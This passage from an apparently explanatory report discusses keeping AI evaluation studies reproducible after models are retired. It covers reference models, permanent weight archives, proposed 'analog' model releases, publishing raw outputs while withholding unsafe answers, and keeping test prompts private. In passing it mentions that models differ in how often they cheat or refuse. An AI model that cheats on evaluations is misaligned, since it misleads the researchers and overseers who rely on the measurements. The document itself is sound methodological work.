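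The second team should not simply subtract the extra five points from the successor's score, because a changed test can affect each model differently, as METR's change of harness did. For the same reason, the team cannot use the reference model to work out how the retired model would have scored on the new version.

Downloadable models can also disappear, because owners can delete or reorganise their repositories. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), a survey of models for analysing maps and satellite images, found 96.8 per cent of them on the code-sharing site GitHub but only 1.6 per cent in a permanent archive. Wolfrath and colleagues advise researchers to deposit the weights in a permanent archive alongside the paper when long-term reproducibility matters.

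*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes extending the method to closed models by law. Within one to three months of deploying a leading model, a developer would have to publish the weights of a smaller, related model, a general description of its training data, and the training scripts or equivalent documentation. The smaller model could help researchers study how a behaviour arises, but it would not reproduce the figures measured on the larger one, because even full-sized models with similar names can differ greatly in how often they cheat or refuse.

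A developer can withdraw a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous, but it cannot take back downloaded copies of published weights. Experiments on the most hazardous abilities are therefore safer with a weaker reference model, although the comparison is less realistic.

### Published transcripts

Saving a model's raw outputs is the easiest way to protect a study against the model's retirement, and a team can do it without anyone's permission. Sarkar saved 293 raw outputs and could still rerun three of the study's main analyses after the models were retired. Sarkar recommends treating the raw outputs, rather than the summary table, as the main product of an evaluation.

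In a refusal study, though, the answers that readers most need to check are often the most dangerous to publish. In the earlier comparison, the new release gave 32 unsafe answers to 500 prompts. The team could publish the other 468 answers and share the 32 only with trusted reviewers. Outsiders could then look for unsafe answers that the judge missed, and the reviewers could look for harmless answers that it wrongly flagged. Somebody should read the 468 before publication, because they would include any unsafe answers that the judge missed.

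Published prompts may end up in the training data of later models, so a team can keep a random subset private for testing those models and publish the rest.

Dong and colleagues want every paper that uses a hosted model to include a plan for after the model is retired. Authors could release the raw outputs, name a downloadable substitute and its score on the same test, or state that exact replication will be impossible. They also want authors to report whether the provider has announced a retirement date. A paper on GPT-4.1 submitted today would have to report a retirement date of 14 January 2027, which may well fall before peer review is complete.
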